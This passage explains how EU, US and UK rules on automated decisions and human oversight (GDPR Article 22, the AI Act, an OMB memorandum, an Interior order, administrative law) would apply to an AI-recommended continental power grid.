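European law gives the strongest protection to individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law, all with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The CJEU applied Article 22 to SCHUFA's credit scores.

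Article 22 of the GDPR barely applies to the approval of a power grid, because that decision is about a project rather than any person's data. A farmer who loses a field to a substation might be able to invoke it if an AI system chose his land by processing data about him. At most, he would get a human decision about his field, and the grid could still go ahead.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

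The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply, so the AI software in the grid's millions of controllers might count as high-risk. The system that recommended building the continent-wide grid probably would not, because it advises on whether to build a supply network and does not help operate one. The Act would then require human oversight of the controllers' software but not of the system that recommended installing it.

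Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the article excludes critical infrastructure systems, so it would not help residents of the federation even if the advisory system counted as high-risk.

American guidance applies more directly to project approvals. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, including testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects areas such as public safety or critical infrastructure. A recommendation to approve a continental grid would qualify. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive the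 requirements, and a future administration can withdraw the memorandum. An agency might also argue that the AI's advice was only one of many inputs, much as SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions.

The Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, has its own order on AI, which covers permits for large projects. Beveridge & Diamond report that the order requires a "human-in-the-loop" and requires staff to maintain oversight and accountability. The phrase "human-in-the-loop" alone does not specify how much time a person must spend reviewing a decision.

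Older rules may matter more than any of these. American courts can set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, so an agency normally has to give reasons that fit the evidence, whether or not it used AI. An agency would probably lose in court if its only explanation was that an AI system had recommended the project. But judges examine the reasons an agency gives, and a language model can write plausible ones, so this requirement is less effective when an agency defers to an AI system but presents a well-written rationale.

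The British nuclear principle is harder to satisfy with a document, because inspectors can question the operator's staff. If the federation had such a rule for power grids, its engineers would have to show that they understand why millions of controllers stay synchronized. They could not do this at present, so the regulator would have to refuse the plan, however good the AI system's record was.
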